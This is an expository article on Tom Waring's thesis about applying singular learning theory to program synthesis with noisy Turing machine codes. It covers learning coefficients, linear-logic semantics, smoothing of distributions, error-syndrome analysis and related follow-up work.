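# Tom Waring's thesis on the geometry of program synthesis

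## What problem does the thesis address?

*Geometric perspectives on program synthesis and semantics* is a master's thesis that Tom Waring completed at the University of Melbourne in October 2021, in the research group of the mathematician Daniel Murfet. Waring describes it as an application of Watanabe's singular learning theory to program synthesis, using Turing machines.

Program synthesis is the task of finding a program from examples of what it should do. Usually many programs fit the same examples. Singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics, can be applied to programs to calculate how to divide belief among those that fit.

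### Finding a program from examples

Running a program means applying its rules to an input to get an output. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021), the paper that came just before the thesis, treats synthesis as the inverse problem of determining, if possible, a Turing machine that produces the given output for each input in a set of input–output pairs.

In one very small test task in the thesis, the inputs are strings of the letters A and B, and the program should accept a string if it contains an A and reject it otherwise. It should therefore accept A, AB, BA and AA, and reject B and BB. The synthesis procedure is given only strings like these paired with the correct answers, not the rule itself.

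A Turing machine is Alan Turing's simple model of a computer. It has a tape of squares with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one square, and an internal state. At every step the machine looks up the symbol under its head, together with its current state, in a fixed table. The matching row determines which symbol to write, which state to enter next, and whether to move left, move right or stay put. For the task of recognising an A, Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, use this table:

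| Symbol read | Current state | New state | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | reject | blank | stay |
| blank | accept | accept | blank | stay |
| A | reject | accept | A | stay |
| A | accept | accept | A | stay |
| B | reject | reject | B | right |
| B | accept | accept | B | stay |

The machine begins in the state "reject" with its head on the first letter. On the input BA, it reads B, stays in "reject" and moves right. Then it reads A and switches to "accept". No row leads back from "accept" to "reject", so it stays in "accept". On BB, it is still in "reject" after two steps, which is the right answer.

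The table, written as a string of symbols, is the machine's code. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine if it receives that machine's code. The one that Clift and colleagues use has three tapes: a description tape for the code, a work tape for the string that the simulated machine is processing, and a state tape for the simulated machine's current state. Strictly, it is pseudo-universal, because it handles only machines with one fixed alphabet and one fixed set of states. The universal machine stays the same from task to task, so the search for a program becomes a search for the right string to put on the description tape.

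Each of the six rows above allows three symbols, two states and three moves, which makes 18 settings per row and 18⁶, or about 34 million, codes to search. A computer could try them all. But with ten symbols and ten states, the number of codes has 248 digits, so a cleverer method is needed.

Neural networks can be trained well by changing the parameters a little in whichever direction lowers the error. A rule table has no such direction. If we change the third row so that the machine stays in "reject" when it reads an A, it never accepts anything, and the number of wrong answers on the six strings rises from zero to four. If we instead change the same row so that the machine writes a B over the A, no answer changes. There is no gradient because there is no setting halfway between "accept" and "reject" at which the error would be slightly worse. As Clift and colleagues put it, discrete codes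 form no nontrivial "space" of programs.

Their remedy is to enlarge the set of codes to include noisy codes, whose entries are probabilities instead of fixed values. Waring's thesis works in this setting. They had two reasons for the change. Gradient descent or random sampling might then find programs, although by 2021 nobody had shown that this works for large ones. The enlarged problem might also allow the use of mathematics that doesn't apply to the discrete one, such as Bayesian inference and SLT.

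### Weighing programs by the evidence

Bayesian inference assigns each candidate program a probability and revises it as examples arrive. The starting probability is the prior, φ(w), where w stands for a code. The likelihood is the probability that the code w gives to the outputs actually observed. Multiply the two, rescale so that everything adds up to one, and the result is the posterior, the degree of belief in w after seeing the data. For n examples D_n, with inputs x₁ to x_n and outputs y₁ to y_n, Bayes' rule reads

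p(w | D_n) = φ(w) · p(y₁ | x₁, w) · … · p(y_n | x_n, w) / Z_n,

where Z_n is the rescaling constant.

For ordinary codes this only eliminates candidates, since an ordinary code gives each output probability one or zero. Three candidate rules might be: accept everything, accept if the first letter is A, and accept if any letter is A. All three fit the example "A, accept". The example "B, reject" eliminates the rule that accepts everything, and "BA, accept" eliminates the rule about the first letter. Once only correct codes remain, further examples don't change their probabilities relative to each other, which are still those the prior gave them. Even this toy task has many correct codes. For instance, the machine in the table never reaches the blank square in the state "accept", so all 18 settings of that row give a correct program.

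The choice among correct programs then depends only on the prior. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on inductive inference in the 1960s, proposed a well-known prior that makes Occam's razor precise. As Troiani and Murfet (2026) describe it in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, a program of length ℓ gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. But rule tables with the same symbols and states all have the same number of entries, so their codes are equally long and this prior gives them equal weight.

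With noisy codes, the likelihood can take any value between zero and one. A code that gives the right answer with probability 0.99 on each example has a likelihood of about 0.82 after twenty examples, while a code that does so with probability 0.9 has a likelihood of about 0.12. Neither is ruled out, but the first likelihood is almost seven times the second. More importantly, a correct program now has neighbours, codes that are almost the same and almost right. The total posterior probability in the region around a correct program can differ greatly from one correct program to another.

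The measure of "almost right" is the KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which compares the true distribution of outputs, q, with the model's predictions, p:

K(w) = Σ_x q(x) Σ_y q(y | x) log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x, w) ].

If each input has one correct output, K is the average of −log(probability of the correct output), with natural logarithms. K is about 0.105 for a code that is right with probability 0.9 on every input, about 0.010 at probability 0.99, and zero at certainty. (To keep zeros out of the logarithm, Murfet and Troiani mix a tiny fixed chance of error into both the truth and the model.) K is never negative, so wherever it equals zero, as it does at every correct program, it is at a minimum and its slope is zero. This literature calls such points singularities.

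After n examples, the likelihood of w relative to that of a perfect solution is roughly exp(−nK(w)). At n = 1,000, a code with K = 0.01 keeps only about 1/20,000 of its weight, while a code with K = 0.001 keeps more than a third. The posterior weight around a solution therefore comes almost entirely from nearby codes with K below about 1/n. It depends on the volume of that set and how fast the volume shrinks as n grows.

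### The learning coefficient

Classical statistics has an answer for regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and K curves upward in every direction away from the optimum, like a bowl. For small ε, the volume of the region where K is at most ε shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters.

Most models of practical interest are singular. Carroll's introduction to the subject, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, gives neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models as examples. In a singular model, several parameters can give the same predictions, or K can be flat to second order in some direction, called a degenerate direction. Clift and colleagues found both in program synthesis. The classical formulas fail for singular models because they assume that K is shaped like a bowl.

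The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT to replace them. The central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, state the rule that defines it. As ε goes to zero, the volume of parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the best behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

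where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often one.

An example with one parameter shows what λ measures. If K(w) = w², then K is at most ε for w between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent of ε, 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval is ten times as long for the flatter function, and the ratio grows as ε gets smaller. A lower learning coefficient λ means a more degenerate solution, with more near-optimal parameters around it.

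A simpler measure than the learning coefficient λ is the number of directions in which K curves. This works if the other parameters have no effect on K, but it fails for K(w) = w⁴. The second derivative there is zero at w = 0, so the count gives zero effective parameters even though moving w changes K. The learning coefficient gives half a parameter, if we read 2λ as the effective number. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through a case with two parameters, K(a, b) = a²b². Here K is zero along both axes, and the region where K is at most ε has an area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). So λ is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

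These examples are easy because K is a simple product of powers. In general, finding λ exactly requires a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that brings K into such a form. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe this as intractable for most systems, so researchers usually estimate λ by sampling parameters near a solution.

### From volume to belief

The step from volume to posterior weight is now short. Only codes with K below about 1/n count, so set ε = 1/n: the weight around a solution shrinks like n to the power −λ. The negative logarithm of that is λ log n. Watanabe proved a precise version for the free energy F_n, which is −log Z_n for the whole parameter space, or the same integral over a single region:

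F_n = nL_n(w∗) + λ log n + lower-order terms.

L_n(w∗) is the average negative log probability that the best parameter w∗ assigns to the observed outputs, so the n term measures fit, while the log n term measures complexity. Low free energy means high posterior weight. For a regular model, λ is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, the standard penalty for extra parameters. For a singular model, the penalty is smaller. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that λ/n is also, to leading order, the error a Bayesian learner makes in predicting new data.

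Two correct programs fit the data equally well, so their n-terms cancel and only the difference in λ remains. If one has λ = 1 and the other λ = 2, their free energies differ by log n, and the posterior weight around the program with λ = 1 is larger by a factor of about n, or about 1,000 with 1,000 examples. The prior may be the same for both programs. The whole difference comes from how the predictions respond to small changes in each code. Murfet (2023), in *Algorithms as Phases*, calls this internal model selection, since the choice happens inside a single model as the data accumulate, whereas statisticians are used to choosing between models.

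The factor of 1,000 leaves out the lower-order terms. If the constant terms of the two free energies differ by 3 in the other direction, the factor drops to about 50. Murfet and Troiani expect such terms to matter particularly in program synthesis, and they treat the learning coefficient as only a starting point for the theory.

A wrong program can also outweigh the correct one until there are enough examples. By Murfet's derivation, their weights are equal when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, where n is the number of examples. If the wrong program's loss is 0.01 worse per example but its λ is lower by one, then, ignoring lower-order terms again, it has about 37 times the weight of the correct program at 100 examples. The weights are equal at roughly 650 examples, and by 2,000 the correct program has more than 200,000 times the weight of the wrong one.

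## How does a program become a point on a smooth landscape, and what did Waring add?

Comparing programs by their learning coefficients only makes sense if K, the KL divergence, has a value at every noisy code and varies smoothly between codes. That requires a rule for running a table whose entries are probabilities. Several rules are possible, and they lead to different landscapes. The rule behind Waring's thesis goes back to Clift and Murfet's *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic* (2018). Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, also lists James Clift's 2017 master's thesis on the subject, and dates the first version of *Geometry of Program Synthesis* to October 2020, a year before Waring finished.

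### The space of noisy codes

Write Σ for the set of tape symbols and Q for the set of states. The ordinary codes form a product with one factor for each row of the table, that is, for each pair of a symbol σ and a state q:

W^code = ∏_(σ,q) Σ × Q × {left, stay, right}.

If ΔX stands for the set of all probability distributions on a finite set X, the noisy codes form the space

W = ∏_(σ,q) ΔΣ × ΔQ × Δ{left, stay, right}.

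For the machine that recognises an A, a distribution over the two states is a single number between zero and one, or a point on a line segment. A distribution over the three symbols, or over the three moves, takes two numbers and is a point in a triangle. Each row of the table has 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 parameters, so the six rows have 30. In general a row has |Σ| + |Q| parameters, and the dimension of W is |Σ||Q|(|Σ| + |Q|). This grows quickly, and W has 240 dimensions for a task Clift and colleagues also study, checking whether a string has as many As as Bs, which uses four symbols and six states.

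The ordinary codes are the corners of W, where every distribution puts all its probability on one value. Near a corner, a row that gives "accept" at the corner itself might give "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with 0.01. The symbol and state that label each row stay certain, and so does the input string.

### Running a noisy code

Suppose that the row for reading a B in the state "reject" is uncertain, so that with probability h the machine enters "accept" when it should have stayed in "reject". Everything else in the table is certain. On the input BB, the machine needs this row twice.

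Clift and colleagues draw a fresh sample every time the universal machine looks at an entry of the code. Both samples must be right for the machine to reject BB correctly, so the probability of a correct rejection is (1 − h)². If they instead drew an ordinary code at random once before the run and kept it, the row would be right or wrong for the whole run, and the probability would be 1 − h. For h = 0.1, the probability is 0.81 with fresh samples and 0.90 with a single draw.

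Fresh sampling also applies to everything that depends on the code. After one step the simulated machine's state is uncertain, and the universal machine has to look at that state several times during the next step, since it compares it with the label of each row in turn. Each comparison uses an independent sample. Murfet and Troiani describe this as a chain of requests: to sample the current state, the universal machine goes back through the previous steps and samples whatever produced it, until it arrives at the description tape. A strange consequence is that the state can come out as "reject" in one comparison and "accept" in the next, so that two rows match in the same step, or none. (On BB these extra cases happen to cancel, and the probability is still exactly (1 − h)².)

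Clift and colleagues interpret this as the belief of a "naive" Bayesian observer, who treats quantities as independent even if they share a source. An ordinary Bayesian observer would track the joint distribution of everything on the tapes, which makes the calculation much harder.

Their detailed design of the universal machine has a fourth tape, the staging tape, to control the noise. The machine scans the whole table, copies the instructions from any matching row onto the staging tape, and only then updates the work and state tapes. Without this delay, uncertainty about the state could become uncertainty about how many steps the simulated machine has taken. For a table with N rows, a simulated step takes 10N + 5 steps of the universal machine, or 65 for the table with six rows.

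The result is a function Δstep^t(x, w) that takes an input x and a noisy code w and returns a probability distribution over the state after t simulated steps. If w is an ordinary code, all samples of an entry agree, and the function gives the ordinary result with certainty. The function is also smooth, because each output probability is a polynomial in the entries of w. The probability of a particular sequence of samples is a product of these entries, and the probability of an output is the sum of these products over all the sequences that lead to it.

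These are the probabilities p(y | x, w) in the formula for K. Clift and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many equally likely inputs and each has one correct output, every perfect code lies on the boundary of W, where at least one probability is zero. Away from the boundary, every entry has some chance of taking every value, so sequences of samples that lead to a wrong answer can occur. But a perfect code need not be at a corner, because a row that the machine never uses can have any distribution. For recognising an A, they describe a family of perfect codes with 14 free dimensions out of the 30.

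### Why linear logic comes in

Fresh sampling might look like an arbitrary choice. Its justification comes from linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987.

In ordinary logic, a proof may use an assumption as often as it likes. In linear logic, it must use each assumption exactly once, unless the assumption is marked "!", which permits copying and discarding. A proof of B from A can also serve as a program that turns data of type A into data of type B. So a proof in linear logic is a program that makes explicit how many copies of each input it uses and where they go. Murfet and Troiani encode t steps of the universal machine as what they call a plain proof, in which the number of copies is the same for all inputs.

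A semantics assigns a mathematical object to each formula and each proof. Clift and Murfet use the Sweedler semantics, which assigns vector spaces to formulas and linear maps to proofs. One can add and scale vectors, so the mixture 0.9·accept + 0.1·reject is a legitimate input, just as "accept" is. Two copies of the mixture are

(0.9·accept + 0.1·reject) ⊗ (0.9·accept + 0.1·reject).

Multiplying this out gives weight 0.81 to the pair (accept, accept), 0.09 to each of the two mixed pairs, and 0.01 to (reject, reject). Those are the probabilities for two independent draws. With one shared draw, the mixed pairs would have probability zero. Encoding the machine in linear logic and running it on mixtures therefore gives the rule of fresh sampling.

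The semantics also includes a notion of derivative, due to Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier. If a program uses n copies of an input, its derivative is the sum of the n results obtained by replacing one copy at a time with a different value. Clift and Murfet calculated such derivatives for several encodings of Turing machines. They showed that the derivatives are rates of change of the probabilities that arise in the semantics, and applied this to synthesising Turing machines by gradient descent. On the input BB, for example, the probability of a wrong answer is 1 − (1 − h)². Its derivative at h = 0 is 2, which is the number of places in the run where a single bad sample changes the answer.

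The 2018 paper gave the relaxation and its derivatives for Turing machines in general. The 2021 paper by Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge applied the relaxation to a specific universal machine, analysed the resulting K using singular learning theory, and implemented it all in software for small sampling experiments.

Murfet and Troiani say linear logic is not needed for this. One could instead list the routes by which samples travel from the code to the output, and define the noisy execution from that list. They prefer the logical version because it explains where the routes come from. They do think the choice of relaxation matters. Under many relaxations, unused parts of a code would give flat directions of K, but in their opinion a generic relaxation has no precise relation between small changes to the code and meaningful changes in how the program runs. They place Waring's thesis in the line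 of work that connects the semantics of linear logic with statistical learning theory, which explains the last word of its title.

### What the thesis is cited for

Murfet and Troiani cite the thesis mostly alongside the earlier papers. They credit all three works with constructing the map from programs to singularities, and they mention the thesis when discussing running times, unused code and the comparison of programs by their posterior weight.

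The construction above uses the same running time t for all inputs. With t = 2, the machine that recognises an A gives the wrong answer on BBA, because it reaches the A only at its third step. Longer strings need a larger t. Murfet and Troiani accept a fixed t as a limitation and refer to Clift and Murfet and to Waring for more general synthesis problems. One option, which Clift and colleagues take from the 2018 paper, is to make a time limit part of each input.

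The landscape around a correct program can depend on t no matter how large t is, even if every program of interest has halted by then. This is because the learning coefficient λ also depends on what happens near the correct program, and a program that normally halts may fail to halt after a misread instruction.

On unused code, the 2021 paper has a theorem. Suppose that a correct program uses only some of the available symbols and states. The rows for the remaining combinations never affect the output, so their entries can vary freely while K stays at zero. Only the rows in use constrain the code, and each has |Σ| + |Q| parameters. The theorem gives the bound

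λ ≤ ½ · (number of rows in use) · (|Σ| + |Q|).

With ten symbols and ten states, W has 2,000 dimensions, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 1,000. The machine that recognises an A still needs only its six rows, so its λ is at most 60.

This is a version of Occam's razor, since a program with few symbols and states must have a fairly low λ. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a longer program can also have a low λ if many of its entries hardly matter. Clift and colleagues note that λ depends on how a program uses each symbol and state, whereas length depends only on how many it uses.

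Murfet and Troiani don't separate Waring's contribution to these ideas from that of the earlier authors. But they credit one idea to Waring alone, an "elegant trick" for dealing with zero probabilities.

### Smoothing both the truth and the model

A correct program and the true distribution both give wrong answers probability zero. They therefore lie on the boundary of the probability simplex (the set of all distributions over the possible outputs), where K is hard to work with.

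For example, suppose a program has a single parameter e, the probability that it gives a wrong answer. Then K = −log(1 − e), which is close to e when e is small, so the slope of K at e = 0 is 1. The usual argument that a non-negative function has zero slope wherever it reaches zero doesn't apply, because e = 0 is at the edge of the allowed range. So this correct program isn't yet a singularity.

A remedy is to mix a little randomness into the distributions. Murfet and Troiani treat all wrong answers as one outcome, so that there are just two outcomes, right and wrong. Smoothing by a fraction μ replaces a probability p with (1 − μ)p + μ/2. Clift and Murfet had introduced the idea of moving distributions off the boundary in 2018, and Waring's trick was to do it to the truth as well as the model. With μ = 0.1, the values of K in the example are:

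| Smoothing | e = 0 | e = 0.001 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| model only | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| truth only | infinite | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| both | 0 | 0.0000084 | 0.00077 |

If we smooth only the model, K cannot reach zero, because even a perfect program seems to err 5% of the time while the truth never does. If we smooth only the truth, K is infinite for a perfect program, and the best program is one that errs 5% of the time. Smoothing both keeps the zero at e = 0. It also makes the slope there zero, because K is now about 8.5e² for small e.

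K can then be compared with a simpler function, which Murfet and Troiani define as

H(w) = Σ_x q(x) · p(wrong answer | x, w)².

In the example, H is e². More generally, near any correct program the smoothed K lies between two constant multiples of H. K and H therefore have the same learning coefficient and the same degenerate directions, although their curvatures in other directions can differ. H is a polynomial because the probability of a wrong answer is a polynomial. Its coefficients can be calculated exactly and related to the program's steps, which is hard to do with the logarithms in K.

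A drawback of smoothing is that it changes λ. Without smoothing, K is at most ε when e is at most about ε, so λ = 1. With smoothing, e can be as large as about √(ε/8.5), so λ = 1/2.

The same halving occurs at every correct program if there are finitely many inputs. Near such a program, the unsmoothed K is roughly the average probability of a wrong answer, while H is the average of the squared probabilities. With finitely many inputs, H lies between constant multiples of the square of the average probability, and squaring a function halves its λ. Smoothing therefore never changes which of two correct programs has the lower λ, but it halves the difference. If λ differs by 2 without smoothing, it differs by 1 with smoothing, and the posterior advantage at 1,000 examples falls from a factor of about a million to about a thousand, leaving aside lower-order terms. The factor ½ in the bound for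 unused code also depends on smoothing, and without smoothing the same argument gives a bound twice as large.

Murfet and Troiani suggest choosing μ so small that it would probably go unnoticed in experiments. But in the one-parameter example, K behaves like e² only when e is well below μ. With far fewer than 1/μ examples, most of the posterior is at larger values of e, where K is roughly proportional to e, so the posterior behaves as if λ were 1. The value λ = 1/2 becomes accurate only with many more than 1/μ examples, which means many millions if μ is one in a million. By then the data will probably contain some of the artificial errors.

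## Does the geometry show how a program works?

Two very different programs could have the same learning coefficient λ, so it is a stronger claim that the landscape around a program reflects the steps the program takes to reach its answers. The first experiments, which Clift and colleagues reported in 2021, tested a weaker claim, that λ for a synthesis problem is well below the value for a regular model of the same size.

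### The experiments of 2021

They used the tasks of recognising an A and checking whether a string has as many As as Bs. Their program for the second task crosses out one A and one B at a time and accepts if nothing is left over.

Clift and colleagues explored the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that moves from one noisy code to another and in the long run visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. They estimated λ from the samples using a result of Watanabe's. Raising the likelihood to a power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, flattens the posterior, so the samples include worse codes. The average of nK then grows roughly in proportion to T, with slope λ. For example, the average is T/2 for K(w) = w² and T/4 for K(w) = w⁴. Clift and colleagues fitted a line through five temperatures for each dataset and averaged the slopes.

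| Task | Longest string | Estimated λ | λ of a regular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an A | 7 | 8.1, 6.5 | 15 |
| Recognising an A | 8 | 4.6, 4.4 | 15 |
| Recognising an A | 9 | 5.3, 4.0 | 15 |
| Recognising an A | 10 | 3.2, 3.4 | 15 |
| As many As as Bs | 5 | 4.4 | 120 |
| As many As as Bs | 6 | 4.0 | 120 |
| As many As as Bs | 7 | 3.9 | 120 |

The first task has two estimates per row, one for each temperature range. Each dataset had 200 strings for the first task and 100 for the second, and the simulated machines ran for 10 and 42 steps respectively.

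All the estimates are well below the regular values, but Clift and colleagues call them rough, and the trend in the table supports that caution. The estimates fall when longer strings join the data. In theory λ can't, because longer strings only add inputs on which a code can be wrong. A possible cause is that few random strings lack an A. On average, about six out of 200 do when the strings have four to seven letters, and between three and four out of 200 when they have four to ten. A code that accepts almost everything then fits nearly as well as a correct one.

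Each estimate is also for a whole problem, whose λ is the lowest λ of any perfect code, so the estimates don't compare one program with another.

Clift and colleagues also related λ to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Their version is the fewest rows (used symbols times used states) that a correct program can use. If the task is to print a fixed string and the running time is long enough, this agrees with the usual definition up to a constant factor. Applying the bound for unused code to the shortest program gives an upper limit on λ for the problem. For the second task, however, their program uses all 24 rows, so the limit it gives is 120, about thirty times the estimates of λ. If the estimates are even roughly right, something other than program length makes λ low.

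### Counting the errors that matter

Murfet and Troiani look for the explanation in how the universal machine behaves when it misreads the code. For a given correct program, w_i is the probability of one particular misreading, such as "reject" in place of "accept" in a certain row. Every w_i is zero for the program itself.

An error syndrome is a record of which reads of the code went wrong during one run, and how. The influence function g_i(x) counts the syndromes that contain a single error, of type i, and make the output on x wrong. It is a whole number, and can exceed one because a run may use the same entry many times. When all the w_i are small, runs with two or more errors are rare, so

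p(wrong answer | x, w) ≈ Σ_i g_i(x) w_i.

The function H, which has the same learning coefficient and degenerate directions as the smoothed K, is the average of the square of this probability. Its second derivatives at the program are therefore

∂²H / ∂w_i ∂w_j = 2 Σ_x q(x) g_i(x) g_j(x),

or twice the average of g_i g_j. A direction is degenerate exactly when the first-order effects of its errors cancel on every input. This can happen because each error is harmless on its own, or because errors in different entries have proportional effects. Murfet and Troiani prove a similar formula for all higher derivatives, with syndromes that contain several errors.

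### Thirty directions for recognising an A

They work this out by hand for the program that recognises an A, with two steps and six equally likely inputs: A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. The program has 30 possible misreadings. For 24 of them, a single error never changes an answer. The other six are:

| Probability | Row | Misreading | Critical reads on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank, reject | accept, not reject | B: 1 |
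| b | A, reject | reject, not accept | BA: 1 |
| c | A, accept | reject, not accept | A, AB and AA: 1 each |
| d | B, reject | accept, not reject | B: 1, BA: 1, BB: 2 |
| e | B, reject | stay, not right | BA: 2 |
| f | B, reject | left, not right | BA: 1 |

The effect of misreading b depends on the input. On BA, the machine reads the A in its second and last step, so an error there gives the wrong answer. On A, it reads the A in its first step and has one step left. In that last step, the universal machine samples the state separately for each row it checks. If only the sample for the row "A, reject" is wrong, that row matches by mistake but still leads to "accept", the right answer. If only the sample for "A, accept" is wrong, no row matches and the state remains "accept".

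Putting the counts into the formula gives, to second order,

H ≈ (1/6) · [3c² + (a + d)² + 4d² + (b + d + 2e + f)²].

There are four independent squares, so H curves in only four of the 30 directions. Of the 26 degenerate directions, 24 come from the harmless misreadings. The other two come from trade-offs within the last square, since e has exactly twice the effect of b and f has the same effect as b.

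The count of four non-degenerate directions, which Murfet and Troiani call remarkable, could not have been higher than six, because each of the six inputs contributes one square to H. This limit holds for programs of any size.

The two trade-offs would require a negative error probability, and Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that these directions point out of the space of noisy codes. Inside that space, b + d + 2e + f is small only if all four probabilities are small. For H to be at most ε, all six probabilities in the table must be of order √ε or less, so λ is at least 6/2 = 3. Counting only the four independent squares would give 2. The other 24 misreadings do harm only in combination, so they can be as large as about ε^(1/4) and add at most 24/4 = 6 to λ. The λ of this program on the two-step task is therefore between 3 and 9.

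### From errors to structure

One can predict the effects of some other features of a program without a full calculation. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with separate rows, so that errors in the rows for one group never affect the other. If entry i is in one set of rows and entry j is in the other, g_i(x) g_j(x) is zero on every input x, and the corresponding second derivative is also zero. The matrix of second derivatives therefore has blocks of zeros that match the program's two branches.

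Error correction affects the higher derivatives. If a program gives the right answer despite any C errors, it takes at least C + 1 errors to produce a wrong answer, and H has no terms of degree below 2(C + 1). With d possible misreadings, this gives λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)), so correcting a single error halves the general upper bound on λ from d/2 to d/4.

No program with a fixed running time can correct every error, though, because no later step can repair a mistake in the last one. Murfet and Troiani therefore prove the bound only for a chosen set of misreadings, with the rest of the code free of noise. For the 24 harmless misreadings above, the bound is λ ≤ 6. They leave open whether adding error correction to a program lowers its λ in the full space, since the added rows are also subject to error.

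They conclude that Bayesian inference can favour some ways of computing a function over others, because the posterior depends on the local geometry, and the geometry depends on how errors spread through a run. They call this structural Bayesianism, and write that inference favours programs that "not only predict *well* but predict *properly*".

The mathematical steps of this argument are sound, but Murfet and Troiani note that the internal structure of a program has no general formal definition, so they can only support the claim with examples. Their examples don't include two correct programs for the same task whose learning coefficients they calculate and find to differ. They introduce a second program for recognising an A, which the sampler found in 2021, but they compare it with the first only for misreading b, where the two agree.

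### A larger test

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include Murfet and Troiani, compares 38,019 programs for one task. The inputs are strings of As and Bs or strings of 0s and 1s, and the machine should accept those that contain an A or a 0. The programs are finite automata, which only read and move right. They have two spare states besides "start", "accept" and "reject". All of them give the right answers on a finite set of test strings.

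Some of these automata visit one spare state only on the way to "accept" and the other only on the way to "reject". Others go through the same spare states on the way to both answers. Tracing the runs shows all this, so Snikkers and colleagues could check whether the landscape contains the same information.

Snikkers and colleagues used susceptibilities, a technique first developed for neural networks. Each susceptibility measures how the typical loss from varying one entry of the code responds when one input becomes slightly more common in the data. A program's susceptibilities form a matrix, with one value for each pair of input and entry. They prove that if a program keeps its paths to "accept" and "reject" separate, two particular blocks of the matrix have rank at most 2, meaning that every row of a block can be built from two patterns. In their numerical estimates, only the automata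 with separate paths had such blocks.

Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 doesn't change the task. A second theorem shows that if a program treats the two alphabets alike, apart perhaps from a swap of its spare states, its susceptibilities have a matching symmetry.

This is better evidence than the hand calculation, because the researchers determined the structure independently of the landscape. Susceptibilities can also detect structure that second derivatives miss, and the paper gives a minimal example. But the automata are still tiny, and Snikkers and colleagues knew which properties to look for.

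### What the landscape depends on

An obvious objection is that the geometry depends on the universal machine as much as on the program. Murfet and Troiani themselves give an extreme example, in which a universal machine recognises part of a program and, instead of running it, takes the answer from a built-in look-up table. Errors in the skipped part then have no effect, so the geometry no longer reflects that part's structure.

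Murfet and Troiani accept this. In their view, the internal structure is in the process of executing a table of rules, not in the table itself. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because the landscape then shows how a particular universal machine runs a program. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the universal machine, but only up to a constant, and they know of no comparable theorem for the geometry. The same applies to their encoding in linear logic, which they regard as natural but not the only possible one.

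Clift and colleagues had thought this dependence could be useful. A search can get stuck near wrong programs with a very low λ. Building subroutines into the universal machine, which amounts to using a higher-level programming language, would change the learning coefficients and might make the search get stuck less often.

The fixed running time is harder to defend. A principled way to justify it would be to prove that the posterior gives exponentially little weight to programs that a small error can keep from halting. Murfet and Troiani would like such an argument but don't have one.

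Influence functions also make the warning about lower-order terms concrete. If a run reads an entry 1,000 times and every read is critical, the range of nearly optimal values for that entry is about 1,000 times narrower than if only one read were critical. This leaves the learning coefficient λ unchanged but adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the free energy. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ would add the same amount. For programs with long runs, comparing learning coefficients alone could easily give the wrong ranking.

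### Induction over programs

*From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, connects SLT with programs in another way. AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field of Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction. The post starts with ordinary programs of the same length and gives them equal prior probability. If a program needs 20 of the 100 available bits, the other 80 can take any value, so it occurs in 2⁸⁰ versions. A program that needs 30 bits occurs in 2⁷⁰ versions and has about a thousandth of the weight. Simpler programs therefore get more weight, even though the prior isn't defined in terms of simplicity. Unused rows lower λ for noisy codes in a similar way.

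The post then derives a similar result for neural networks. Take any setting of the parameters that predicts well. A Bayesian learner's total error is at most the error of that setting, plus a chosen tolerance ε for each example, plus

log₂(volume of all parameters / volume of parameters that agree with it to within ε).

The second volume is defined much like the one that defines λ, except that the predictions must agree on every possible input. SLT only requires a small average error over the training distribution. Requiring agreement on every input makes the bound valid even if later inputs are unlike the training data.

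Goodfire also shows that the choice of universal machine matters little for predictions, even with limits on time and memory. Changing the machine adds roughly the length of a simulator to the error bound, provided the new machine has enough time and memory. This doesn't contradict Murfet and Troiani, because the volume in the post includes every parameter setting with nearly the same outputs, however it computes them. The bound therefore applies to the learner's predictions, not to how any one program works.

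It is still a conjecture that neural networks favour functions that short programs can compute. According to the post, this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. An attempted proof for transformers that reason step by step failed because unused parameters in a network are rarely free to take any value, unlike unused bits in a program.

Troiani has since studied the link through Solomonoff induction. SMRI, a mathematical research institute in Sydney, listed Troiani's talk "Smooth Solomonoff induction" for 20 November 2025 (SMRI, 2025). In September 2026, Troiani and Murfet published a theorem about the Solomonoff distribution M, which gives a string of data a high probability if many short programs produce it.

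Their proof constructs a single program that imitates Bayesian learning. The program uses random bits to choose a small cube in parameter space, prints a data point sampled from the model at the centre of the cube, moves to a smaller cube inside it, and continues in this way. The cubes shrink fast enough that the error in the log-probability of the t-th data point is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program's probability for the whole dataset is always within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's Z_n. Since M includes this program, Watanabe's formula for the free energy gives

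−log M(data) ≤ nL_n(w∗) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The left side is in effect the length of the best description of the data. For 1,000 examples, the λ log n term is about 30 bits if λ = 3 and about 150 bits if λ = 15.

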